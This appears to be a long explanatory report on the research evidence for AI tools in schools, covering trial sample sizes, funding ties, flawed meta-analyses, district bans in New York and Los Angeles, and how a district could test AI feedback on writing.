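| 20 | 1.25 SD | Tracing a plan before writing code |
| 50 | 0.79 SD | Analyzing physics data in Cologne |
| 148 | 0.46 SD | The median new paper on student tools |
| 770 | 0.20 SD | Personalized practice in Taiwan |
| 6,997 | 0.07 SD | Math tutoring in Tennessee |

An effect of 0.79 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to above about 79% of it, which very few teaching methods do. The trials in Taiwan and Sierra Leone found effects of 0.15 and 0.258 SD, and a trial with 50 students would usually fail to detect either.

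The rule describes chances, so a trial sometimes detects a smaller effect. With 770 students, Chung and colleagues had a little better than an even chance of detecting the 0.15 SD they found. Adjusting for students' earlier scores lowers the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect, by about 30% if those scores explain half of the variation in the final ones. Assigning whole classes rather than individual students raises that limit. By the rule, the 1,423 students in Sierra Leone would be enough to detect 0.15 SD, but the trial assigned only 48 classes, and its margin of error implies a limit of about 0.33 SD.

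"No significant difference" therefore means little in most of these papers. If an AI tutor really raised scores by 0.2 SD, a trial with 50 students would still have about an 89% chance of finding no significant difference. It takes 784 students to detect an effect of that size reliably. Apart from the analysis of ALEKS records, only five of the 28 new papers on student tools have that many. One of the five is the trial in Sierra Leone, and two are the Coursemojo studies, which didn't assign students at random.

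Small trials that do find a gain can overstate it. With 50 students, the gap between groups has to reach about 0.55 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2 SD, any significant gain will be nearly three times that size or more. The gains in the Taiwanese trial of ChatGPT's Study Mode may be exaggerated for this reason.

If AI raised scores by one standard deviation, as some meta-analyses suggest, even a trial with 50 students would detect it 94% of the time. Several small trials without a significant gain are therefore good evidence against an effect that large, though they can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

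### Who ran the studies and who paid for them?

Ten of the new papers on student tools have K-12 participants, and six of those report learning gains. Four of the six are about products from Google or Coursemojo:

- **Gemini in Sierra Leone.** Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI wrote the report, and Google published it. An outside organization wrote and scored the tests.
- **Learn Your Way.** This is also a Google product. Heldreth and colleagues recruited their 58 students through a company called Bold Insight.
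- **Coursemojo in Tennessee and Texas.** The research firm LXD Research published both reports. Walker and colleagues don't say who paid for them.

The British AI tutor trial in the March review also tested a Google model, and Google wrote the trial report with Eedi, an online math company.

This pattern doesn't prove bias. The product studies compared a tool with ordinary lessons or a textbook, while two of the papers without a clear gain used a harder test, comparing AI feedback with teachers' feedback and one chatbot with another. But a company can choose which trials to run and publish, and checking each paper's methods can't reveal unpublished trials.

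The ALEKS study is harder to judge. McGraw Hill owns the program and employs four of the five authors, but their main finding, that students now learn less from some ALEKS practice, is unfavorable to the product. The company could still benefit if schools responded by buying more supervised testing.

Ignoring company research would leave schools with much less evidence, since companies hold the data and can pay for large trials. But most companies don't offer even their own research. Apfel (2026) reports in *EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* that EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, looked at ten vendors that had added AI features. Only one provided outside evidence that the features improved learning.

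In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Williamson warns that if academic research on AI looks unreliable, technology companies may become the main trusted source of evidence and promote their results through marketing. He points to Google's school trials and to OpenAI's tools for measuring what students learn with Study Mode.

SCALE has ties to some of the research it reviewed, and Google.org is one of its funders. Loeb co-wrote the Tutor CoPilot paper, the strongest evidence that AI can help educators improve learning, with Carly Robinson, whom the acknowledgments list as the review's reviewer. Demszky, another author of that paper, led two more of the 12 papers on educators. Walker and colleagues disclose their funders, but they don't say whether Loeb and Robinson stayed out of decisions about their own paper.

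The review process included safeguards. The team published its criteria and questionnaire, and at least two people read every accepted paper. One researcher drafted each finding, a second checked it, and at least two more reviewed it. All of these people belong to SCALE, so these checks are not outside review, but anyone can compare an accepted paper with the published criteria.

The review's conclusions also don't read like a sponsor's, since many are mixed and some are unfavorable to AI. The larger weakness is that its summary table doesn't show who built each tool or paid for each study, so a superintendent can't tell from the table which gains come from a company's own report.

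The 52 papers are also not fully independent of one another, because some share authors. Sungu is an author of the Turkish math trial, the Turkish trial of an assistant for teachers and the Tennessee trial. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani worked on both the Turkish math trial and the Taiwanese one. These are four of the most informative studies in the review. Their results include gains, losses and no clear effect, so there is no sign that the researchers favor one answer. But researchers who work together often design trials in similar ways, so a repeat of the Turkish math trial by an unconnected team would add more than another paper from the same group.

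### Does it matter that most papers are not peer-reviewed?

Walker and colleagues mark only two of the 32 new papers as peer-reviewed: Barcaui's study of Brazilian business students and Fütterer and colleagues' German trial of study prompts.

Their own reference list shows seven more papers in journals or conference proceedings, which brings the total to nine of 32, or 28%. Heldreth and colleagues and Henze and colleagues published in journals. The papers by Chan, Lim, Meyer, Ozturk, Zhao and their colleagues appeared in the proceedings of conferences on learning and AI.

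The reviewers don't explain the difference. Reserving the label for journals would explain why they left out the five conference papers, but not the two journal articles. Perhaps they recorded each paper's status when they first collected it and didn't update the table after publication.

Whether a paper is peer-reviewed or a preprint is a poor guide to its quality. Barcaui's study passed peer review even though 29% of the students were missing from the final test. Contractor and Reyes's trial at Middlebury is reported in a preprint, but its design is much more careful. A practical drawback of preprints is that they can change, as the Middlebury paper seems to have done between July and October.

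### Long-term effects and inequality

Walker and colleagues accept that the evidence doesn't show whether learning gains last. A longer trial could find smaller or larger gains. Students may lose interest in a new tool, or they may get better at using it, as those in Sierra Leone seem to have done over eight weeks. Harm could also build up. A student who copies one set of fractions problems loses one lesson, but after two years of copying may start algebra unable to work with fractions at all.

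Long trials are hard to run because researchers can't easily keep AI from the comparison group. More than half of American teenagers already use it for school, so a year-long trial of an AI tutor might end up comparing students who have two chatbots with students who have one. That would make the tutor's effect look smaller than it is.

The evidence on inequality is even thinner. The few results by group mostly compare students by earlier achievement, and they conflict. The strongest students gained most in Sierra Leone, but beginners gained most in Taiwan. Two older studies in the March review also conflict. When university students in Germany and the Netherlands learned Python with ChatGPT, those who knew little beforehand fell further behind. In an American trial, smart glasses that showed teachers which students were struggling narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students.

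None of this evidence shows whether AI widens the gap between rich and poor students. The Tutor CoPilot trial took place in schools that serve many low-income families, but it had no comparison with richer schools, so it can't show which students would benefit more. Although the Texas report on Coursemojo has "equity" in its title, Walker and colleagues give no results from it for separate groups of students.

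Sample size is part of the reason. To find out whether a tool helps one group more than another, researchers have to estimate two effects and subtract them, which combines the errors of both. For two groups of equal size, the rule becomes:

smallest detectable difference between effects = 11.2 ÷ √N

A trial needs about 3,100 students to detect a 0.2 SD difference in effect between two groups of students, four times the 784 it needs to detect an overall effect of 0.2 SD. In the median new student paper, the trial could reliably detect a difference only if one group gained at least 0.92 SD more than the other.

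### Do results from older AI models still apply?

At least four trials in the March review used GPT-3.5. At least eight of the new trials used GPT-4o, and two used GPT-5. Students in the Sierra Leone trial were using Gemini 3.0 Pro by the end. Walker and colleagues edited their text with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer than any model they name in the trials.

Some findings depend more on what students do than on how good the model is. A student who copies a correct solution gets no more practice than one who copies a wrong one. Clear explanations can make students think they have learned more than they have, and newer models write clearer explanations. Students who don't ask a tutor for help won't benefit from better answers. These findings probably still apply. The harm from copying could grow because newer systems can do more of an assignment.

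Findings about how well AI teaches are more likely to be out of date. The plain chatbot in Turkey got about half of the practice problems right. A current model makes far fewer mistakes and can read a student's handwriting or diagram, so it could notice errors that an older chatbot would have missed. The English trial in which notes beat a chatbot might have a closer result today. Findings about teachers' materials are also more likely to be out of date, although better worksheets wouldn't necessarily restore the personal voice that Sungu suspects was missing from lessons in Turkey.

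However, a newer model doesn't guarantee more learning. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5's comments produced no clear gain over comments educators had written in advance. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that a better model alone would have turned the older disappointing results into gains.

### The audit of 39 positive meta-analyses

Policymakers often treat meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into a single average, as the best kind of evidence. According to The Hechinger Report's *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (26 October 2026), all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education reported substantial benefits. Some of the averages are very large. *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* cites 0.92 SD from 29 studies, by Dong and colleagues, and 1.10 SD from 85 studies, by Tlili and colleagues. The larger effect would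 move a student from the middle of the class to above about 86% of it.

Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech, a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of the 39. He checked a sample of the studies behind them and the statistics used to combine the results. The Hechinger Report describes several kinds of error:

- **References that don't exist.** Some links led to unrelated papers, and some of the underlying studies cited work on generative AI dated before the public could use it.
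- **Impossible statistics.** Some published numbers could not be correct.
- **Unfair comparisons.** In one study, nursing students who spent three hours a week studying with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions.
- **Outcomes other than learning.** One study measured whether talking to a chatbot made students less anxious.

O'Neill concluded that none of the 14 gave a valid basis for its claims. They had appeared in journals from major publishers, including Springer Nature and Wiley, and other papers had cited them more than 3,000 times. One of the 39, a study of ChatGPT by Wang and Fan, appeared in a Nature journal in May 2025. The publisher retracted it almost a year later, after two Norwegian researchers complained. Wang and Fan never replied to the publisher, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

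The audit covers only 14 papers, so the other 25 may be better. Justin Reich, an MIT professor who hosted a webinar on the audit, calls all the meta-analyses flawed, which goes further than this evidence allows. Loeb also took part in the discussion, so the audit's supporters and SCALE aren't entirely separate.

Other researchers have found similar problems, though. Lawson and colleagues examined two meta-analyses of ChatGPT, including Wang and Fan's, which was later retracted. In most of the underlying studies, students with and without ChatGPT had not received comparable teaching, so ChatGPT might not have caused the difference in results.

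*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by Bartoš and colleagues, is the largest check, combining 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. It found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. Correcting for this bias reduced the average effect by about two-thirds, to 0.196 SD. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.323 SD.

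The results also varied so much that the average is almost useless for predicting a particular tool's effect. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that a new study could find anything from a loss of 1.5 SD to a gain of 1.9 SD. Effects of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 6th percentile at one extreme and the 97th at the other.

### How averaging can inflate an effect

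An average can easily mislead when it combines different outcomes. At Middlebury, the few students who used ChatGPT mainly to write for them scored 1.50 SD higher than students without AI on the essay they wrote with it, and 0.14 SD lower on a later essay written without it. Averaging the two results gives a gain of 0.68 SD, which hides the fact that the benefit disappeared on the later essay. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* identifies the choice of outcomes as a key weakness of recent meta-analyses.

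Publication bias can inflate an average even if every study is sound. Suppose AI truly raises scores by 0.2 SD, and many teams each run a trial with 50 students. If journals publish only the statistically significant gains, every published effect will be at least 0.55 SD, and the average will be about 0.7 SD. Adding more studies published this way shrinks the average's margin of error without correcting the average, so the inflated result looks more certain.

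This worry is plausible. O'Neill found that two-thirds of the invitations to submit papers on AI in education specifically asked for research on its benefits.

Larger trials should limit the damage, because meta-analyses normally give them more weight. But when results vary a lot, the standard method assumes that each study measures a somewhat different effect. It then calculates weights like this:

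weight = 1 ÷ (chance error of the study² + spread of true effects between studies²)

The range Bartoš and colleagues report implies a spread of roughly 0.9 SD. With that spread, a trial with 50 students and a chance error of 0.28 SD gets a weight of about 1.12, while a trial with 7,000 students and an error of 0.02 SD gets about 1.23. The larger trial has 140 times as many students but counts only about 10% more, so a few dozen small, weak studies can easily outweigh the one large trial a school would most want to know about.

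### What SCALE loses by not averaging

Walker and colleagues avoid these problems by describing results in words. But readers then tend to count how many studies found a gain, which can mislead them as badly as averaging the results.

If 20 trials tested the same tutor, each with 50 students, and the true effect were 0.2 SD, about two would find a significant gain. A reviewer summarizing the results in words would probably report that most studies found no benefit. Pooling the trials would give a sample of 1,000 students and almost a 90% chance of detecting the gain.

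Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, told The Hechinger Report that averaging every use of AI makes as little sense as asking whether math education works. The solution is to pool studies that ask the same question. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026) covers only generative AI in mathematics and is updated as new studies appear. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers only programming and treats finishing a task and learning from it as separate outcomes. It also recalculates the average with each study left out in turn, to check whether any single study largely determines the result.

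| Who pooled the results | What they pooled | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tlili and colleagues | 85 studies of many kinds of AI | 1.10 SD |
| Dong and colleagues | 29 studies of many kinds of AI | 0.92 SD |
| *LLAMA LIMA* | Generative AI in mathematics | 0.50 SD after correction for publication bias |
| Bartoš and colleagues | 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses | 0.196 SD after correction for publication bias |
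| Contractor and Reyes | 14 experiments with a final test without AI | 0.19 SD |
| O'Neill | 44 well-designed experiments | About zero |

The averages tend to be lower where researchers corrected for publication bias or chose studies more carefully. The figure for mathematics is an exception, but its true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.72 SD. O'Neill's figure is preliminary, and the effects in his 44 experiments ranged from very helpful to very harmful, so an average of zero doesn't mean that AI has no effect.

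SCALE's findings fit the lower part of the table. The review includes many trials without a significant gain, which suggests less publication bias than in a literature where 39 out of 39 averages are positive. Including preprints probably helps, because researchers can post a disappointing result without persuading a journal to publish it. But Walker and colleagues don't test for publication bias, and some disappointing trials may never have been written up.

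Downes (2026) also criticizes such strict selection, in a comment on *An Audit Finds Serious Flaws in Research on AI in Education*. He is responding to a researcher's remark that only 20 of almost 900 studies were good enough, which appears to refer to SCALE's March review. He writes that anyone could make such a selection, and that what counts as quality is less clear in education than in medicine. SCALE can answer part of this, because it uses published federal standards to judge whether a comparison is fair. Those standards don't cover whether the lesson was realistic or the test measured anything worth learning, so a study of a one-hour session with paid adults can meet them.

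### The OECD and Harvard

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, reaches similar conclusions in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. General-purpose chatbots may improve students' written work without improving their exam results, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results*. *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports the OECD's finding that gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when students lose access to AI. The OECD also sees promise in AI that supports tutors, particularly in math.

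This agreement is reassuring, but it probably isn't independent confirmation. SCALE found only 20 strong causal studies in its March review, so both organizations probably relied on the same few trials.

The OECD and the November review differ on educational tools. The OECD considers AI tools grounded in research on learning to be more effective than general-purpose chatbots. Fesler and colleagues largely agreed in March, but Walker and colleagues have since qualified that view because of newer trials. The November review is the better guide on this point.

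Harvard's Graduate School of Education takes a different approach with Compass Collaborative, which it launched in November 2026 to apply decades of research on human development to decisions about AI (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard Graduate School of Education Launches Initiative To Guide AI Use*, 2026). The school's dean, Nonie Lesaux, said people were having to make these decisions faster than the evidence could keep up. Langreo (2026) reports in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* that the project's guidance draws on 5,000 studies and that AI's effects can depend on a child's age and the skill the child is developing.

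Harvard and Stanford agree that AI can help or harm learning depending on how students use it. Much of Harvard's evidence is probably about how children learn in general, not about what happens when they use a chatbot, because SCALE's whole collection of research on AI in K-12 education had only 1,686 papers in June. Few of those could show cause and effect. The gap between Harvard's figure of 5,000 and Stanford's 52 papers is therefore a poor measure of how strong their evidence on AI is.

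That broader research is most useful where trials of AI are missing. SCALE found no study of a student tool with children below grade 5, so its review offers a first-grade teacher no direct evidence on whether an AI reading program will help. The teacher can use research on child development to judge whether a program provides what six-year-olds need to learn to read, but only a trial can show whether children read better with it.

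## What can schools decide on this evidence?

The November review doesn't support banning AI from all schools or giving every student a chatbot. It can help a district choose a use of AI worth testing, and Walker and colleagues advise education leaders to test it in their own schools. The largest districts have made much broader decisions, mostly before the review appeared.

### Restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

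On 2 September 2026, New York City barred students from preschool through grade 8 from using generative AI in school. The ban lasts for the 2026–27 school year and affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the announcement from the mayor's office. The city makes exceptions for some students, such as those with disabilities who need AI as assistive technology.

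New York City high schools can apply for five pilots, which will include at most 50,000 students. Students get 15 minutes a week with Quill, a reading and writing program, and 20 with Edia, a math coach. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI but may not grade with it, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. A group of students, parents, educators and others will recommend future policy in April 2027.

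Los Angeles announced a wider restriction the same day. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the district blocked generative AI on its laptops and tablets for an estimated 378,000 students. Previously, students aged 13 and older could use approved tools after a lesson on responsible technology use. The block also applies to students' own devices, but only while they are signed in to a district account. A committee will recommend a longer-term policy by the end of the school year, according to K-12 Dive.

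Both districts had also blocked ChatGPT soon after its release, then moved toward allowing it in 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). A complete ban is harder now because companies are building AI into so many other products, as Klein points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

Other districts had to decide quickly after Google opened its Gemini chatbot to K-12 students of all ages in August (Jiang, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, 2026). Chicago dropped its plan to give Gemini to high school students this year but kept an AI literacy tool for younger children (Eng, *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year*, 2026). In October, Frederick County voted 6–1 to restrict AI in every grade, weeks after introducing Gemini (TechSpot,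 *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI, banning it across all grades*, 2026).

### Gemini in Miami

Miami-Dade, the third-largest district, took the opposite approach and in 2025 began giving Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students. It was the largest such rollout in the country at the time, according to WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025). Staff had spent months comparing nearly a dozen tools for accuracy, privacy and fairness, and had tried to provoke the chatbots into giving offensive answers. In February 2026, the district added practice exams for the SAT, a college entrance test (Miami-Dade County Public Schools, 2026).

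One English teacher had tenth graders write a paragraph about free will and ask Gemini for comments. Gemini gave one student full marks and noted no major errors. The teacher's older students had liked getting comments immediately, but that doesn't show whether they learned to write better.

Florida's Board of Education has since approved a rule that requires parents to opt in before students use AI teaching tools directly (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). The rule gives districts until July 2027 to adopt their own policies (Florida Department of Education, *Internet Safety Policy*). Districts will have to review whether each tool improves student outcomes, but they can approve a tool that no independent study has tested.

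Schools must also offer a comparable tool without AI to students whose parents don't opt in. Comparing the two groups' grades could be misleading, because families who opt in may differ from those who don't. A district could make a fair comparison by randomly choosing which of the students whose parents opted in get the AI tool.

### The campaign for a moratorium

Parents and teachers campaigned for the restrictions in both New York and Los Angeles (Merod, 2026, *A summer of AI bans in schools*). Haimson asked New York to pause student use and sign no new contracts for products that use AI (*Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*). Supporters brought more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall (Bamberger, *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*), and 29 of the 51 city council members also asked for an immediate pause, according to the news site ArcaMax. The New York campaigners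 got a one-year pause for younger students instead of the two years they wanted for everyone.

In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Casap argues that blanket bans could deny children early help with reading, citing an AI program that New Mexico uses to assess young readers. The article compares the backlash against AI to families turning away from vaccines. The comparison is weak because vaccines have decades of strong evidence behind them, whereas SCALE found no causal study of a student AI tool with children below grade 5.

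Microsoft has responded to the backlash with promises about safety and privacy. In September it accepted contract terms written by the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, and on 2 December it published a parents' guide to its AI tools in schools. Keierleber describes the main terms in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. Microsoft can't train AI on data from students or teachers, must report data breaches within 72 hours, and can't offer chatbots designed to create emotional attachment. Districts can end the contract and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms.

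About two dozen districts have expressed interest, and Anthropic has adopted the same terms. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the moratorium, called them "a giant nothingburger". The terms do give districts enforceable rights, but a tool could meet all the ones Keierleber describes without teaching students anything.

### Does the review support a ban or a rollout?

Journalists and advocates have used SCALE's work in this dispute, sometimes inaccurately. Keierleber links to the November review when describing parents' concern that AI has "unclear benefits" for learning, which is a fair summary. Meltzer begins an article on the review with "Most AI tools don't help students learn". That claim is too strong, because researchers haven't tested most of the tools schools use, and many of the trials were too small to detect a modest gain.

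*Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), by the nonprofit Accelerate, says that none of the 20 strong studies in the March review took place in American K-12 settings. In the review, Fesler and colleagues said this only about studies of tools for students. The 20 studies include several American ones of tools for K-12 teachers and tutors, such as Tutor CoPilot.

New York and Los Angeles acted two months before the November review, so it can't have been their reason. Their policies fit its evidence only in part:

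- **Younger children.** A pause costs little known benefit, since there are no causal studies below grade 5.
- **Middle school.** The case for a ban is weaker here. Some of the most encouraging results come from sixth graders using Coursemojo and from students in grades 7 and 8 using Gemini in Sierra Leone. New York's ban covers all three grades.
- **High school.** The best evidence of harm comes from Turkish students in grades 9 to 11 who copied answers from a chatbot. New York's short, supervised pilots should make copying less likely.
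- **Homework.** Students can still copy answers at home on their own devices, whatever their school blocks.
- **Teachers.** New York lets teachers plan lessons with AI, although students in Turkey lost motivation after their teachers received an AI assistant.

The evidence for a general rollout is no better, because none of the 52 papers tests giving every student in a district open access to a chatbot. In Sierra Leone, students used Gemini in lessons that teachers planned and led. Miami's chatbot has some protection against copying. When an official asked it for an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, it offered to help structure one instead. But in the Turkish trial, a chatbot that withheld answers prevented a drop in exam scores without raising them.

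Much of the disagreement is therefore about which side should have to prove its case. Supporters of a moratorium want evidence that the tools work before children use them, while opponents worry about what children will miss in the meantime. The review can't settle that question, and it doesn't measure privacy or the value of time with teachers and classmates, which are among the reasons districts have given for their limits.

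A temporary ban should at least produce better evidence for the next decision. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said New York would spend the year studying AI's effects, but the ban covers everyone through grade 8, so the city has no similar students using AI to compare them with. The high school pilots offer a better chance to make such a comparison. Any high school can apply, and officials consider each application separately. If more suitable schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the rest. So far, New York City Public Schools has said only that it is developing a "limited evaluation plan".

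### How a district could test AI feedback on writing

Walker and colleagues advise leaders to judge whether a specific use of a specific tool serves its purpose in their own setting. Their example is a school that uses AI to help teachers give feedback. The school could check whether teachers give more useful comments in the time they have, and whether students later do better on their own. The reviewers don't say how to run such a test, but the earlier trials suggest a workable design.

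Suppose a district wants to try AI-drafted comments in ninth-grade English for one semester. Teachers grade every essay draft first. For a random half of the students in each class, they then see the AI's suggested comments, which they can send, edit or ignore. For the other half, they write comments as usual. Both groups have the same teachers and lessons, and the district tells all the students the same thing about the use of AI.

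The main weakness of this design is that a teacher may get an idea from the AI and use it in comments to all students, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. The district can avoid some of this by assigning whole classes instead, but it will need many more students.

| What to measure | How to measure it | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' time | Record the minutes spent on each draft, including reading the AI's suggestions | Letting a few long pauses distort the average |
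| Quality of feedback | Have experienced teachers rate a random sample of comments without knowing which involved AI | Only counting the comments |
| Unaided writing | Give students a new topic in class, without AI, about a month after the last comments | Grading with the same AI that drafted the comments |
| Motivation | Survey interest, enjoyment and confidence before and after the semester | Asking only whether students liked the comments |

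The district should choose unaided writing as its main measure before the trial starts. Otherwise, it might be tempted to emphasize whichever result looks best.

It also needs enough students. The rule for the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect also gives the number of students required:

students needed = (5.6 ÷ effect in SD)²

An effect of 0.15 SD, the size of the gain from personalized practice in Taiwan, requires about 1,400 students. If the district assigns whole classes, it has to multiply that number, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar scores:

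multiplier = 1 + (class size − 1) × within-class correlation

A within-class correlation of 0.10 means that a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes. With classes of 25, the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.10, or 3.4. Adjusting for a writing test taken before the trial can reduce the numbers again. The last column assumes that this test explains half of the variation in final scores, both within and between classes.

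| How the district assigns the tool | Students needed | With an earlier writing test |
|---|---|---|
| Student by student | 1,400 | 700 |
| By whole classes of 25 | 4,700 (about 190 classes) | 2,400 (about 95 classes) |

With 1,400 students assigned individually, the margin of error is about 0.1 SD either way. If both groups wrote equally well, the district could rule out a gain or loss much larger than that. The tool might still be worth buying if it saved teachers time.

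However, the trial could miss a loss of motivation. Motivation fell by 0.11 SD in Turkey, and a trial with 1,400 students would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting an effect that small. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,600 students.

### What can a small district do?

A district with 300 ninth graders could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.32 SD, or 0.23 SD with a good earlier writing test. It has several better options than running the full trial alone:

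- **Work with other districts.** Five districts of this size would have 1,500 students between them. They would need to use the same tool, writing topics and scoring, and each would assign its own students at random.
- **Concentrate on the teachers.** If 300 students each write four drafts, the district can time 1,200 rounds of comments. The Michigan trial had only 11 teaching assistants, but that was enough to show a large increase in the number of comments.
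- **Switch the groups.** Each student could get AI-assisted comments on one essay and ordinary comments on another, in random order. Comparing students with themselves makes the results more precise. This works for the quality of comments and revisions, but not for lasting learning, because students may carry over what they learned from the first essay.
- **Use other people's evaluations.** Schwartz (2026) reports in Education Week on a new website that reviews individual AI learning tools. It identifies some promising products and warns that others could hurt achievement.

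Even a small district should avoid comparing teachers who volunteer with those who don't. If it can afford the tool for only half of its teachers, it can choose that half by lottery and give the others the tool the next semester.

### Accelerate's evaluations

Accelerate has paid for the kind of local evidence that most districts can't produce alone. In the 2025–26 school year, it commissioned independent evaluations of AI tools, covering about 21,000 students in 14 states. The researchers compared students who used a tool with similar students who didn't. Accelerate designed the studies to meet Tier 2 of the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on schools. Tier 2 is the second-highest of the law's four levels of evidence, below randomized trials.

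These studies could add a great deal to the five American K-12 papers on student tools in the November review. But like other quasi-experiments, they can't rule out unmeasured differences between users and non-users. And because Accelerate chose products that schools were already using, from companies that had agreed to be evaluated, the results may be better than those for AI products in general.

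When Accelerate announced the evaluations on 23 September, it promised to publish a summary of each one over the next few months, even if the results were disappointing. The announcement contains no measured effects, only praise from schools for Immerse, Goblins and Quill. A teacher in Newark credits Quill with "tremendous growth" in students' ability to find evidence in a text. Quill is also in New York's pilots, so a result for it would be useful to the group advising the city before its April report.
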